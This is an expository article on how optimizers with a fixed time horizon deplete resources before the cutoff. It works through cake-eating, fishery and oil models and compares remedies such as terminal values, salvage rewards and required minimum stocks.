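# How optimizers with a fixed time horizon use up resources before the cutoff

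## What it means for an objective to stop at a fixed date

An optimizer chooses whichever available plan scores highest on some measure, called its objective. People, companies, government ministries, planning software and artificial agents can all be optimizers. Most objectives add something up over time, such as profit, wellbeing or reward, so whoever defines one has to decide how far into the future to count. Often they choose a fixed date, such as ten years from now, the end of a contract or the year 2050. Only what happens up to that date then counts toward the score.

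A fixed end date matters for anything that can outlast it. Oil in the ground or fish in a lake may be very valuable to somebody the next day, but they add nothing to the score, so an optimizer that follows the score has no reason to leave them there. Economists study this as a problem of saving and using up resources. Operations researchers, who build mathematical models for planning, know it as a defect that can arise in their models. Moral philosophers consider it as part of the question of what people owe to those who come later.

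### Stocks, objectives and what one more unit is worth

The classroom version is about a cake. In QuantEcon's *Optimal Savings I*, an online economics lecture, a person starts with a whole cake and decides in each period how much to eat and how much to keep. Write $x_t$ for the cake that exists at the start of period $t$ and $c_t$ for the amount eaten in that period. The next period then starts with

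$$x_{t+1} = x_t - c_t.$$

Eating $c$ units yields a benefit $u(c)$, which economists call utility. Each additional slice eaten within a period adds less utility than the one before, so it makes sense to spread the eating over several periods.

The cake is a stock, meaning the amount of a resource in existence at a given time. It is exhaustible because it cannot regrow; oil and metal ores are the usual real examples. A renewable stock can regrow, so its equation has a growth term, $x_{t+1} = x_t + g(x_t) - c_t$. If a lake holds 100 tonnes of fish and the fish add 10 tonnes a year, people can take 10 tonnes every year forever, as long as they leave the original 100. An oil field can't sustain any rate of pumping forever. Emptying the lake also removes the fish that would have bred, so the loss includes future catches as well as the fish taken.

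A stock can be something other than a natural resource. Walker (1995), in *Evaluating End Effects for Linear and Integer Programs Using Infinite-Horizon Linear Programming*, works with a model that the United States Army used to plan enlistments and promotions. The stock in that model is trained soldiers, which an army runs down by failing to recruit.

The objective in the cake problem is a weighted sum of utilities. With a last period $T$ it reads

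$$u(c_0) + \beta u(c_1) + \beta^2 u(c_2) + \dots + \beta^T u(c_T).$$

Here $\beta$ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 by which each further period's utility is multiplied. If $\beta = 1$ there is no discounting and every period up to $T$ counts equally. The date $T$ makes this a fixed horizon: a set date after which nothing that happens counts in the objective. The date itself is the cutoff. (QuantEcon's own version has no cutoff. The sum runs on for ever, and a $\beta$ below 1 does the work of making later cake count for less.)

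The value function $v_t(x)$ is the best total that the optimizer can achieve from period $t$ onward, starting with $x$ units. With two periods left, no discounting, and a utility equal to the square root of the amount eaten, the best plan for 8 units is to eat 4 in each period, for a total of 2 + 2 = 4. With 9 units the best total is about 4.24, so the ninth unit adds about 0.24. This is its shadow price, the amount by which the objective would rise if one more unit were available. For small units the shadow price is the slope of the value function, and QuantEcon shows that along the best plan it equals the utility of eating one more unit today.

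In this notation a fixed horizon comes down to one line:

$$v_{T+1}(x) = 0 \quad \text{for every } x.$$

If the objective stops at the cutoff, a full lake and an empty one have the same value the day after, and the shadow price of a fish on that day is zero. An optimal plan therefore leaves nothing usable behind, with some exceptions; the next section gives the derivation. A finite horizon doesn't require that price to be zero, though. In *The Problem*, a page of lecture notes on decisions over time by Mansour (1999), the agent takes no action at the final step and instead collects a profit that depends on the position it has reached.

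### How much each year counts

A fixed horizon is easy to confuse with ordinary discounting because both favour the near future. Nakano and Nishimura (2024), in *Optimal longevity of a dynasty*, call the fixed horizon "binary discounting", in which utilities before the horizon are not discounted and those beyond it are discounted completely. They contrast it with compound discounting, which reduces the weight a little every period. The table compares a ten-year cutoff with two compound schedules from HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), the British finance ministry's guidance for officials who assess public projects.

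| Year | Fixed horizon, cutoff at year 10 | UK standard schedule | UK reduced schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.966 | 0.971 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.709 | 0.744 |
| 11 | 0 | 0.685 | 0.722 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.051 | 0.077 |

The standard schedule uses a rate of 3.5 per cent a year for the first 30 years, 3 per cent up to year 75 and 2.5 per cent after that, which together give the figure for year 100. The reduced schedule leaves out the half a percentage point for pure impatience, and officials use it as a check on projects that run past 50 years. Both schedules apply to costs and benefits in money. The standard 3.5 per cent includes 2 points because the Treasury expects later people to be richer, so an extra pound will benefit them less. The remaining 1.5 per cent a year corresponds to $\beta$ in the formula above, which multiplies utility, and gives a $\beta$ of about 0.985.

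Up to year 10, the fixed horizon gives the future more weight than the standard schedule does. It weights year 10 the same as today, while the standard schedule reduces that year's weight by almost three tenths. From year 10 to year 11, the discounted weight falls by about 3 per cent and the fixed-horizon weight falls to zero. If the 3.5 per cent rate held for ever, the years after year 10 would carry about 71 per cent of the discounted weight on all future years.

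Discounting can still greatly reduce the weight given to benefits in the far future. A benefit of £1 million in year 100 counts as roughly £51,000 in the standard calculation. But a large enough benefit in year 100 can outweigh a small one now, whereas under the ten-year cutoff no benefit in year 100 can, however large.

An agent might also discount at a constant rate because it has a constant chance of dying at each step and does not care what happens after its death, as Lattimore and Hutter (2011) point out in *Time Consistent Discounting*. The Treasury's rate likewise includes 1 percentage point for catastrophic risk. If the world had a 1 per cent chance of ending each year, it would have about a 37 per cent chance of surviving 100 years, so events in year 100 would deserve about 37 per cent of full weight on that ground alone. Someone who thinks the end will come but does not know when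 therefore has a reason to discount gradually rather than use a cutoff. A fixed horizon suits only an agent that knows its end date in advance, which Lattimore and Hutter count as a drawback of "fixed lifetime" discounting.

Discounting and a fixed cutoff can also be used together. Since 2018 HM Treasury has discounted future effects and limited its present-value calculations to 125 years. By then the standard weight has fallen to about 0.027, so the final drop to zero is much smaller than a drop from 0.709 at year 10 would be. The details may change. *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), an independent report commissioned by the Treasury, recommends a starting rate of 3 per cent and, for effects more than 125 years away, an explicit welfare analysis instead of a centrally set rate.

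In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which an agent learns from rewards, a discount factor shrinks the weight on later rewards at each step but never to zero, so it does not set a fixed horizon in the sense defined here. This can cause confusion because people often say the discount factor sets the agent's "planning horizon", as *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lefebvre and Durand, 2025) does. The shorthand is reasonable, because with a discount factor of 0.9 the weight drops below one hundredth after 44 steps, and for many purposes the agent may as well not be looking further.

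### Why a planner would stop counting

An objective sometimes has a cutoff because the planner does not care about what comes later. A company with the right to fish a lake for ten years and no prospect of renewal, for example, will earn nothing from the fish in year 11, so assigning that year a value of zero correctly describes its interests. Lattimore and Hutter define the fixed lifetime similarly, as the case of an agent that knows it will not care about rewards past a certain step. The lake's owner may have every reason to complain when the company returns it empty, but the company has not miscalculated.

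Planning models usually stop for a different reason. Their builders care about later years but cannot carry the calculation that far. A country never finishes building and retiring power stations, so planning them has no natural last year. Ruiz Manuel, Chen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Optimising for the long game* that modellers pick a finite period because they cannot solve the problem over an endless future, and trying to would require increasingly doubtful assumptions. Walker adds that the choice of length is usually subjective and depends on the problem's complexity and the modeller's data.

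Governments also use a standard period because it makes projects easier to compare, a reason that Nellthorp and Ojeda-Cabral's *Residual Values and Appraisal Period in Multimodal Transport Appraisal* gives alongside uncertainty. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the main British guidance on judging public proposals, therefore sets periods of 60 years for infrastructure, 30 for refurbishing buildings, and 10 for regulations and nearly everything else.

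Under the Treasury's guidance, officials agree a suitable appraisal period case by case for proposals whose effects may last more than 60 years, such as vaccination and nuclear waste storage. Nellthorp and Ojeda-Cabral put the useful life of railway and road earthworks at around 100 years. In a consultation on transport appraisal, the UK government acknowledged that major projects could bring benefits for decades or even centuries, and that appraisals did not include benefits beyond the usual 60 years. Taken literally, such an appraisal gives the same score to two plans that differ only in whether they leave sound or crumbling embankments in year 61. It assigns zero value to later benefits that the planners themselves recognise. Operations researchers use the term end effect for any distortion of decisions that comes from stopping the objective at a finite date.

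In other cases the world, or at least the task, ends at the cutoff. The textbook page artint.info's *Agent Design Space* gives the example of a doctor who has time for one test and one treatment, and so has two stages to plan. A board game ends with its last move, and pieces held in reserve are no use to anyone afterwards. Leaving resources unused in such cases would be waste. But clean examples are rarer than they seem. The Green Book gives a five-year contract for IT services as an example of a short, well-defined proposal. The organisation will still need computers after those five years, and the Green Book tells officials to count the cost of moving to another system when the contract ends.

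The mathematics is identical in all these cases. In Nakano and Nishimura's model, for example, the horizon is the number of generations in a dynasty, so nobody is left to consume anything after the cutoff. But they also describe the horizon as a discounting scheme that gives no weight to later generations, which suggests that those generations might exist but not be counted. The optimal plan is the same under either reading.

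An emptied stock is therefore not enough to tell whether something has gone wrong. That depends on whether the planner would give up anything before the cutoff to have more of the stock after it. The fishing company would not, and neither would the player on the last move. An energy modeller would, so a plan that runs everything down by the final year is a mistake for the modeller. The answer can also differ between the party that sets an objective and the party that carries it out. A state that grants ten-year fishing rights may care a lot about year 11 even if the company it licensed does not. Depleting the stock is then sound business for the company but the result of a planning error by the state.

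When a modeller has cut a calculation short, a remedy corrects the calculation and brings the plan closer to what the modeller wanted. The fishing company has no such reason to want a remedy, so someone else has to impose it by contract or by law. Three main remedies appear in the literature. The objective can include a terminal value, which assigns value to the stock remaining at the cutoff. The planner can lengthen the horizon so that the cutoff lies well beyond the decisions that matter now. Or the planner can use a receding horizon, which means planning over a window of fixed length, carrying out only the first step, and then planning again over a window of the same length.

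## Why an optimal plan leaves nothing usable at the cutoff

Suppose a person has $S$ units of cake and $T$ periods in which to eat it. They choose the amounts $c_1, c_2, \dots, c_T$ that solve

$$\max \sum_{t=1}^{T} \beta^{t-1} u(c_t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{t=1}^{T} c_t \le S.$$

The constraint is "at most $S$", so the person is free to leave some cake at the end. The proof that they never will uses a rule for spreading the eating over time and a condition on what remains when time runs out.

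### How to spread the eating, and when to stop

Take any plan and move a small bite from one period to the next. The person loses $u'(c_t)$, the utility of one more unit today, and gains $\beta u'(c_{t+1})$, the utility of one more unit tomorrow after discounting. If the gain were larger than the loss, the move would improve the plan. If it were smaller, moving a bite the other way would. In the best plan the two are therefore equal:

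$$u'(c_t) = \beta\, u'(c_{t+1}).$$

Economists call this the Euler equation. It determines how to spread the eating over time but not how much to eat in total, since a person who set aside half the cake and spread the other half correctly would also satisfy it. QuantEcon derives the same equation for a cake with no cutoff, so any difference the cutoff makes has to come from the other condition.

To find it, attach a price $\lambda$ to each unit of cake and write

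$$L = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \beta^{t-1} u(c_t) + \lambda \Big( S - \sum_{t=1}^{T} c_t \Big).$$

In the best plan $\beta^{t-1} u'(c_t) = \lambda$ in every period. One more unit of cake would add the same amount to the score whenever the person ate it, and that amount is the shadow price. The conditions on the leftover cake are

$$\lambda \ge 0, \qquad S - \sum_{t=1}^{T} c_t \ge 0, \qquad \lambda \Big( S - \sum_{t=1}^{T} c_t \Big) = 0.$$

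The last of these is the end condition, which requires the shadow price $\lambda$ times the leftover stock to be zero. At least one of the two must therefore be zero, so the person leaves cake only if another unit would be worth nothing to them. As long as more cake always adds some utility, $\lambda$ is positive and the leftover is zero.

A plan that leaves a slice uneaten is not the best one. The person could raise the score by eating the slice in the last period, with no later loss to the score because later periods don't count.

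$\lambda$ is positive even though the shadow price of a stock is zero the day after the cutoff, because a slice is worth something only while the person can still eat it. That is why they eat it before the cutoff. Lecture notes from Texas A&M University (2023) cover the case in which the final stock can take any value. The shadow price must then fall to zero at the cutoff, because otherwise changing the final stock would raise the total. But the amount of cake can't fall below zero, so the person has to stop eating while they would still like another slice.

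The result applies to more than cake. Azzimonti, Krusell and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic optimization*, a chapter of their graduate textbook, state a general version in which the final stock ends up at the lowest level the rules allow. That level is zero for cake, oil or fish, but it may be negative for money. In *Advanced Macro I*, Kudoh (2025) considers a household that saves and borrows, and has to add a rule that its final wealth cannot be negative. Without such a rule, as Azzimonti and colleagues point out, the household would borrow up to its limit and never repay.

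### A hundred units over ten years

Numbers make it easier to see how much of this comes from the cutoff and how much from impatience. Let utility be the natural logarithm of the amount eaten, so that $u'(c) = 1/c$. The Euler equation then becomes $c_{t+1} = \beta c_t$, and each year's portion is a fixed fraction of the one before. Since the portions must add up to the whole cake,

$$c_1 = \frac{1-\beta}{1-\beta^{T}}\, S.$$

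*The Cake-Eating Problem* (Schmidheiny and Wälti, 2002) derives this formula using the example of a girl whose cake will spoil after ten days. Her cutoff is when the cake itself spoils, so she loses nothing by finishing it by then.

Suppose $S = 100$ and $T = 10$, with time measured in years instead of days. If $\beta = 1$, the person eats 10 units every year. If $\beta = 0.95$, they eat 12.46 in the first year and a little less each year after that, down to 7.85 in the tenth. One more unit of cake would add about 0.080 to the score in either year 1 or year 10, because the smaller portion in year 10 makes up for the discounting. With $\beta = 0.95$ and no cutoff, the best plan is to eat 5 per cent of the remaining cake every year.

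| Cake left at the end of | β = 1, ten-year cutoff | β = 0.95, ten-year cutoff | β = 0.95, no cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 90.0 | 87.5 | 95.0 |
| Year 5 | 50.0 | 43.6 | 77.4 |
| Year 9 | 10.0 | 7.9 | 63.0 |
| Year 10 | 0 | 0 | 59.9 |

A perfectly patient person with a cutoff finishes the cake in year 10, while an impatient person without one still has 59.9 units left after ten years. Impatience changes how consumption is spread over time, but the cake runs out in year 10 because of the cutoff. The person without a cutoff keeps eating and has 7.7 units left after 50 years and 0.6 after 100, but never finishes the cake.

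The cutoff also affects the plan long before it arrives. With $n$ years left and $\beta = 0.95$, the person eats a share $(1-\beta)/(1-\beta^{n})$ of the remaining cake. The share is 12 per cent with ten years left, 22 per cent with five, 51 per cent with two and 100 per cent in the last year. In year 1 they eat two and a half times as much as they would without a cutoff.

These results don't depend much on the choice of logarithmic utility. Branda (2016) solves the problem with a square-root utility, under which people mind uneven portions less. Each portion is then $\beta^2$ times the one before, so with the same cake and $\beta = 0.95$ the portions shrink faster, from 15.20 to 6.04, but the leftover is still zero.

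The Euler equation has a counterpart in market prices, which Harold Hotelling worked out in 1931. Spiro (2014), in *Resource prices and planning horizons*, describes an owner who can leave a barrel of oil in the ground or sell it and bank the money. Owners will do some of each only if both pay equally well, so the price minus the cost of extracting one more barrel has to rise at the rate of interest. In the cake problem, the utility of one more unit corresponds to that net price. It rises by a factor of $1/\beta$ each year, or about 5.3 per cent when $\beta = 0.95$.

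### A stock that regrows

Unlike a cake, many stocks produce something while they are held, so the optimizer has a reason to keep them, but only as long as the product will arrive before the cutoff.

Azzimonti and colleagues work through an example in which capital wears out completely each period and must be replaced from output. If output is proportional to the cube root of capital, utility is logarithmic and $\beta = 0.95$, their formula implies that the person invests about 32 per cent of output when the end is far away, 29 per cent two periods before the last, 24 per cent in the next-to-last period and nothing in the last, so most of the drop comes right at the end.

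In a fishery that regrows fast enough, all of it does. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, test AI agents on a shared resource that lasts for 20 rounds, and the rules are simple enough to solve by hand. Imagine that the resource is a fishery with a single owner who does not discount. It starts at its full size, $k$. If $y$ fish remain after a catch, the next round starts with

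$$y + 2y\left(1 - \frac{y}{k}\right)$$

fish, or with $k$ if that is smaller. An owner who takes half of a full stock leaves $k/2$, which regrows to exactly $k$. An owner who takes everything leaves nothing to breed, and the fishery is gone for good.

Backward induction solves a fixed-horizon problem by finding the best choice in the last round and then working back one round at a time.

- **Round 20.** Nothing that happens later counts, so the owner takes everything. A full stock is worth $k$.
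- **Round 19.** Taking everything yields $k$ now and nothing in round 20. Taking half yields $k/2$ now and leaves a full stock for round 20, which is worth $k$. The total is $1.5k$, so the owner takes half.
- **Round 18.** Taking everything still yields only $k$. Taking half yields $k/2$ plus the $1.5k$ just calculated, or $2k$.

Each additional round before the cutoff adds another $k/2$ to the value of conserving, while the value of emptying the fishery stays the same. So the owner conserves for 19 rounds and takes everything in the twentieth, for a total of $19 \times k/2 + k = 10.5k$.

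An owner might hope to do better with a catch somewhere between half and all. In round 19, for instance, they could take $0.6k$. The remaining $0.4k$ would regrow to $0.88k$, for a total of $1.48k$ over the two rounds, which is slightly worse than $1.5k$. A piece of bookkeeping shows that no such plan can win. Every fish the owner catches was either there at the start or grew later, so

$$\text{total catch} = \text{starting stock} + \text{regrowth} - \text{stock left at the end}.$$

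The starting stock is $k$. There are 19 intervals between rounds, and the stock regrows by at most $k/2$ in each, when the owner leaves $k/2$ to breed. The stock left at the end is at least zero. The total therefore cannot exceed $k + 9.5k = 10.5k$, and the plan above reaches it. The owner looks after the fish to maximize regrowth, then wipes them out to minimize the stock left at the end.

Conserving in all 20 rounds would have yielded $10k$. The final sweep raises the owner's total by 5 per cent but ends every later harvest. The fishery would otherwise have produced $k/2$ a round indefinitely from round 21, so just one more round would have matched the owner's gain from the sweep.

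For 19 rounds this owner does exactly what a permanent steward would do, so someone watching the catches would see no sign of the cutoff until the round in which the fish disappeared. With the cake, the portions are too large from the first year. When the overuse shows depends on how productive the stock is. Taking a fish early reduces the owner's later catches that still count, whereas eating a slice of cake early uses up only that slice.

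Discounting would have to be extreme to change this pattern. If the owner must take either half or all of the fish each round, emptying the fishery before the last round is optimal only when the discount factor $\beta$ is below one half, so that a fish next round counts for less than half as much as a fish now. If the owner can also take amounts in between, a $\beta$ of 0.95 makes them take slightly more than half in the earlier rounds.

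The same thing happens in a model with real data. In *Playing games against nature*, Ermon, Conrad and colleagues (2012) calculated the best harvesting plan for Pacific halibut in one region off Alaska over 33 years, assuming the worst plausible breeding conditions. Their plan alternates between closing the fishery so that the stock can recover and fishing it down again. In the last year it prescribes a large harvest, which they call an artifact of the finite horizon, because there is then "no reason not to exhaust the resource". That harvest accounts for less than 8 per cent of total discounted revenue, partly because the 5 per cent discount rate reduces the weight of revenue in year 33 to about a fifth. The figure doesn't include any harm that losing the fish would cause afterwards.

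### When some of the stock survives

Ermon and colleagues add that the owner exhausts the stock only if harvesting it remains profitable. Azzimonti and colleagues state the general result with a similar qualification, assuming that leaving a larger stock always makes the optimizer worse off now. Where it doesn't, the optimizer has no reason to take the rest, and some of the stock can remain after the cutoff.

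**Extraction costs too much.** Halibut become harder to find as they become scarcer. With the prices and costs that Ermon and colleagues use, catching another pound costs more than it sells for once the stock falls to about 70 million pounds, compared with an estimated 91 million in 1975. Even a fleet with no interest in the following year would stop there, and the survivors could breed. A higher price or a better method of finding fish would lower the level at which the fleet stops.

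Costs can also depend on how fast the owner extracts. In Spiro's model, selling more in one year pushes the price down, and pumping more may push the cost of another barrel up. There is consequently a most profitable amount to extract in a single year, which he calls $E_{\max}$. Beyond it, another barrel costs more than it earns. An owner with a horizon of $T$ years never wants to extract more than $T$ times that amount, so the stock outlasts the horizon if

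$$S > T \times E_{\max}.$$

Suppose an owner has 1,000 million barrels and a 30-year horizon, and profits most by extracting 20 million barrels a year. They will extract 600 million and leave 400 million. If they started with only 500 million, they would extract all of it.

The owner in the first case isn't saving the 400 million barrels for anybody. Those barrels have a shadow price of zero, so the owner pumps at the most profitable rate every year as if the oil were unlimited, and Hotelling's rule no longer applies. An owner who counted later years would hold some oil back from the start. The survival of a stock is therefore poor evidence that its user took the future into account. (In Spiro's full model the owners make a new plan every year, which changes what eventually happens to the remainder.)

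**Wants are satiated.** The cake problem assumed that more cake always adds some utility. If the person never wants more than 8 units a year, they will eat 80 units in ten years and leave 20. The end condition still holds because the price is now zero, since a 101st unit would be worth nothing to them. The University of Toronto's *Mathematical methods for economic theory* notes that the price and the amount left can both be zero. That would happen here with a cake of exactly 80 units, which the person would finish without wanting more.

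Satiation protects the leftover cake only weakly. A plan that leaves 20 good units and a plan that throws them away get the same score, because the leftover units add nothing to the objective. If throwing them away were even slightly convenient, say because they took up space in the fridge, the best plan would throw them away. Objectives that measure money also rarely have a satiation point, since a company with more fish than its staff could eat can still sell the rest.

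**The stock is useful only while intact.** A dam generates electricity as long as it stands, and its owner gains nothing by taking it apart. An owner who ignores benefits after year 30 still wants a working dam in year 30, so the dam will probably still be there for others to use in year 31.

The dam may still be in poor condition at the cutoff. Suppose a repair costs £5 million and prevents losses of £2 million a year from then on. Ignoring discounting, an owner with three or more years left will pay for it, since it saves at least £6 million. An owner with two years left would save only £4 million, so he will let the damage spread. The dam therefore survives the cutoff without the repairs it needed in the final years. This exception disappears if the parts are worth something separately. A copper cable carries power only while it is whole, but an owner who can sell the metal gains by pulling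 it out on the last day.

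## Paying the optimizer for what it leaves: terminal values, salvage rewards and required stocks

Some oil, fish or copper outlasts the cutoff because the owner gains nothing by using it up. Anyone who wants more of it to survive has to give the owner a reason to leave it. In the mathematics, this means replacing the line $v_{T+1}(x) = 0$ with

$$v_{T+1}(x) = W(x),$$

where $W(x)$ is the terminal value of $x$ units left at the cutoff. Backward induction still solves the problem, but it now starts from $W$ instead of zero, as in Andrews and Vladimirsky's *Deterministic control of randomly-terminated processes* (2013).

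A bite saved in the last period now counts for something. Saving it costs the person $u'(c_T)$ and brings them $\beta W'(R)$, where $R$ is the amount they leave. If they eat some cake in the last period and also leave some, the best plan makes the two equal:

$$u'(c_T) = \beta\, W'(R).$$

The person stops when eating one more unit of cake is worth the same as leaving it. Woodward (2024), in *End points and transversality conditions*, describes this as balancing the value of one more unit inside the planning horizon against its value outside. If $W$ is zero everywhere, leftovers are worth nothing, so the person finishes the cake as before.

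### A correct value for what remains

Take the cake of 100 units, ten years, logarithmic utility and no discounting, and let the terminal value be $B \ln R$. Each year's eating then has a weight of 1 in the objective and the leftover has a weight of $B$. With logarithmic utility the person divides the cake in proportion to these weights, so the share left is

$$\frac{B}{10 + B}.$$

If $B = 1$ they leave 9.1 units, and if $B = 10$ they leave 50. The weight $B$ has the same effect as adding $B$ years to the horizon, because sharing $R$ units equally over $B$ years after the cutoff gives a total utility of $B \ln (R/B)$, which differs from $B \ln R$ only by a constant. With a weight of 10, they therefore follow the same plan as they would with a horizon of 20 years, and reach the cutoff halfway through it.

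If the planner cares about later years and discounts them by a factor $\beta$ per year, $B$ can be calculated. Whelan (2025), in *Finite-Horizon Deterministic Dynamic Programming*, works backwards from the last year to find what a stock of cake is worth. In the last year the person eats everything, so $x$ units are worth $\ln x$. One year earlier they are worth $(1 + \beta)\ln x$ plus a constant, and a year before that $(1 + \beta + \beta^2)\ln x$ plus another constant. As more years are added, the weight on $\ln x$ approaches $1/(1-\beta)$, which is 20 when $\beta = 0.95$. Lecture notes by Iskhakov get the same weight in one step by solving $B = 1 + \beta B$, which holds because a cake is worth what the person gets from eating today plus the discounted value of the rest.

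When that value is added at the end of the ten-year problem, ten years of discounting reduce its weight from 20 to $20 \times 0.95^{10} = 11.97$. The ten years of eating have weights of 1, 0.95, 0.9025 and so on, which add up to 8.03. The person therefore leaves 11.97 parts out of 20, or 59.9 units, and eats 5 units in the first year. Without a cutoff they would also eat 5 units in the first year and have 59.9 left after ten, so the cutoff no longer affects the plan.

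Moving the cutoff makes no difference either. With a three-year horizon, the weights are 2.85 for eating and 17.15 for the leftover. They still add up to 20, so the person still eats 5 units in the first year. Similarly, Ashton and Atkins (1979) argue in *Horizon Valuations for Mathematical Programming in Financial Planning* that an exact valuation of a company at the horizon should lead to the same plan whichever date the planner picks. They add that a good valuation has to cover the company's obligations after the horizon as well as its opportunities. For example, a mine that will need cleaning up may have a negative terminal value.

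Ashton and Atkins assume perfect information about those later opportunities, which makes the remedy hard to apply. The weight of 20 is a sum over every year from the cutoff onward, so calculating it requires solving the endless problem, which the planner chose a cutoff to avoid because it was too hard. The cake problem has a one-line answer, but Whelan warns that most realistic problems have no such formula. Spiro observes that a correct end value for an oil owner requires correct forecasts of the oil price for ever, so assuming that the owner has one amounts to assuming an infinite horizon.

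Planners can still approximate the terminal value. If the person in the example used a weight of 10 instead of 20, they would leave 42.7 units, and with a weight of 40 they would leave 74.9. These are large errors, but even the smaller weight preserves far more than a terminal value of zero would. *Learned Terminal Costs for Short-Horizon Model Predictive Control of Autonomous Trucks* (Hamze, Houshmand and colleagues, 2026) used a neural network to estimate the value of a truck's position, because the true value depends on what other drivers will do. In simulated traffic, the controller with this estimate had no collisions and the lowest cost of all the versions tested, including one with a terminal value of zero.

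Planning some steps exactly before applying the estimate also reduces the harm from its errors. *Infinite-Horizon Value Function Approximation for Model Predictive Control* (2025) describes a controller that uses an approximate terminal value to swing up a pendulum. Its total cost was 4.57 when it planned one step ahead and 4.41 when it planned 20, so most of the benefit came from the estimate. But a pendulum obeys known laws and a computer can practise on it thousands of times, which isn't possible with the oil market of 2080.

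### A price for each unit left

Many planners use a salvage reward, a fixed price for each unit that remains, because it is simpler than a value function. The name comes from machinery. In *Steuerungsprobleme mit freiem rechten Endpunkt*, Tauchnitz (2025) explains salvage value as the worth of a machine's reusable parts and materials at the end of the planning period.

Suppose the person with the cake receives $p$ points of utility for each unit left, again with no discounting. Without a reward they would eat 10 units a year, and one more unit in any year would add $1/10 = 0.1$ to the score. A reward of 0.1 or less can't compete with that, so they finish the cake. With a higher reward they eat $1/p$ units a year and leave

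$$R = 100 - \frac{10}{p}.$$

Suppose also that each unit left has a true value of 0.2 to whoever comes next, but the planner has to guess that value. The last column of the table adds the utility from ten years of eating to the true value of what is left.

| Reward per unit, p | Eaten each year | Left at the cutoff | True total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 or less | 10 | 0 | 23.0 |
| 0.11 | 9.1 | 9.1 | 23.9 |
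| 0.2 (correct) | 5 | 50 | 26.1 |
| 0.4 | 2.5 | 75 | 24.2 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 80 | 22.9 |
| 1 | 1 | 90 | 18.0 |

A planner who guesses half the true worth gets the same result as one who offers nothing. Just above the threshold, raising the offer by a hundredth of a point saves 9 units. With a logarithmic terminal value, the amount left changes more gradually, and the person always leaves something, because the first units left are worth a great deal and later ones less.

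A salvage reward that is too high causes hoarding. At a reward of 1, the person lives on one unit a year and leaves 90 units, which are worth much less to their successors than they would have been to the person. The true total is then well below what it would have been with no reward. Even a reward of 0.5 does slightly worse than none, so adding a salvage reward is not automatically the cautious choice. Similarly, Spiro expects that a small end value for oil would reduce the losses from planning over a short horizon, but that a very high one could increase them by making owners conserve too much at first. He also points out that owners who know nothing about the distant future can only guess the value, and that their guesses need not be right even on average.

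When the optimizer sells what it takes at a constant price, a salvage reward can have an all-or-nothing effect. In the fishery from the previous section, the owner reaches the twentieth round with a full stock of $k$ fish. If each fish sells for £1 and the reward for leaving one is 99p, the owner takes them all. At £1.01 the owner takes none, which is also wasteful, because half of the stock would have regrown to $k$ by the next round. A single reward per fish can't account for the fact that the first $k/2$ fish are worth a lot to the next owner as breeding stock, while the rest add nothing to the next round's stock.

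### A required minimum

The planner can also set a quantity instead of a price, by requiring at least $M$ units to remain at the cutoff. This is a terminal constraint. If $\mu$ is the amount by which the score would rise if the requirement were one unit lower, the end condition becomes

$$R \ge M, \qquad \mu \ge 0, \qquad \mu\,(R - M) = 0.$$

An optimizer that must leave a minimum stock at the cutoff will leave exactly that minimum unless it has no use for the extra units. In Woodward's example, a customer who must return a rental car with at least five gallons in the tank, and who pays for the fuel, won't return it with six.

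With a requirement of 50 units and no discounting, the person eats 5 units a year and leaves 50. Lowering the requirement by one unit would raise their score by about 0.2, and a salvage reward of about 0.2 per unit would also lead them to leave 50. The salvage reward and the requirement produce the same plan if the planner knows how much cake there is, but different plans if the planner is wrong about that. In the next table, the planner has set all three rules for a cake of 100 units, but the real cake may be smaller or larger.

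| Actual cake | Left with a reward of 0.2 per unit | Left with a required 50 | Left with a terminal value of 10 ln R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 10 | 50 | 30 |
| 100 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 200 | 150 | 50 | 100 |

Under the fixed reward, the person eats 50 units over the ten years in every case, so only the successors' share varies with the size of the cake. The fixed reward therefore protects the stock least when it is scarce, and a cake of 50 units or less would be eaten entirely. The requirement guarantees the successors 50 units, so the person's share varies instead. The person with the small cake has to live on one unit a year, and nobody could meet the requirement with a cake of 40. The logarithmic terminal value splits every cake equally between the person and the successors.

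Somebody also has to choose $M$. In the discounted example, setting $M$ to 59.9 units would make the plan match the no-cutoff plan in every year, but the planner can find that number only by solving the problem without a cutoff. Spiro notes that a large enough minimum can make oil owners conserve as much as owners with an infinite horizon, or more, while a small enough minimum barely changes their behaviour.

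For the fishery, a required stock works better than a single price. If the owner must leave $k/2$ fish after round 20, they take half the stock in that round, as in every other, and the next owner can keep harvesting $k/2$ a round. The planner needs to know only how the fish breed, not what they will be worth in future.

Requiring an exact target can give much worse results than requiring a minimum or a range. *A Unified Framework for Robust Data-Driven Model Predictive Control with Terminal Ingredients* (2026) compares two controllers that plan six steps ahead. One controller's plan had to reach an exact point by the last step, and its cost was 48.2. The other's plan only had to reach a range around that point, and its cost was 15.7. Reaching an exact point within a few steps takes large, abrupt corrections. A longer horizon reduces the problem because the controller can approach the point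 gradually.

In practice, a requirement is also only as strong as the penalty for missing it. If the owner pays a fine for each missing unit, the requirement works like a salvage reward of the same size on the first $M$ units. A fine of 0.1 or less per unit would not save any of the cake, however large $M$ was.

### Assets that nobody measures

The cases so far involve a single stock that the planner can count. Real owners hand over many things at once, and a reward or requirement usually covers only some of them.

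Suppose a company's licence to fish two lakes, East and West, is about to end. Each lake can hold 50 tonnes of fish, and its stock regrows by the rule in the previous section. East now holds 30 tonnes and West holds 20. Fish sell for £1,000 a tonne. Catching them costs almost nothing in East but £1,200 a tonne in West, so the company doesn't fish there. The state inspects only East, and charges £1,500 for every tonne missing from the required stock.

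If the state requires 30 tonnes in East, the company stops fishing there. Both lakes survive, and within two rounds they can together produce 50 tonnes a round indefinitely. If the state requires 50 tonnes, the company is 20 tonnes short and faces a fine of £30,000. Unless it has a cheaper source of live fish, it will net the 20 tonnes in West for £24,000 and move them to East. The inspector finds East full, but West is now empty, and the company would have had no reason to fish there under the lower target. The stricter target has therefore halved the future catch to 25 tonnes a round.

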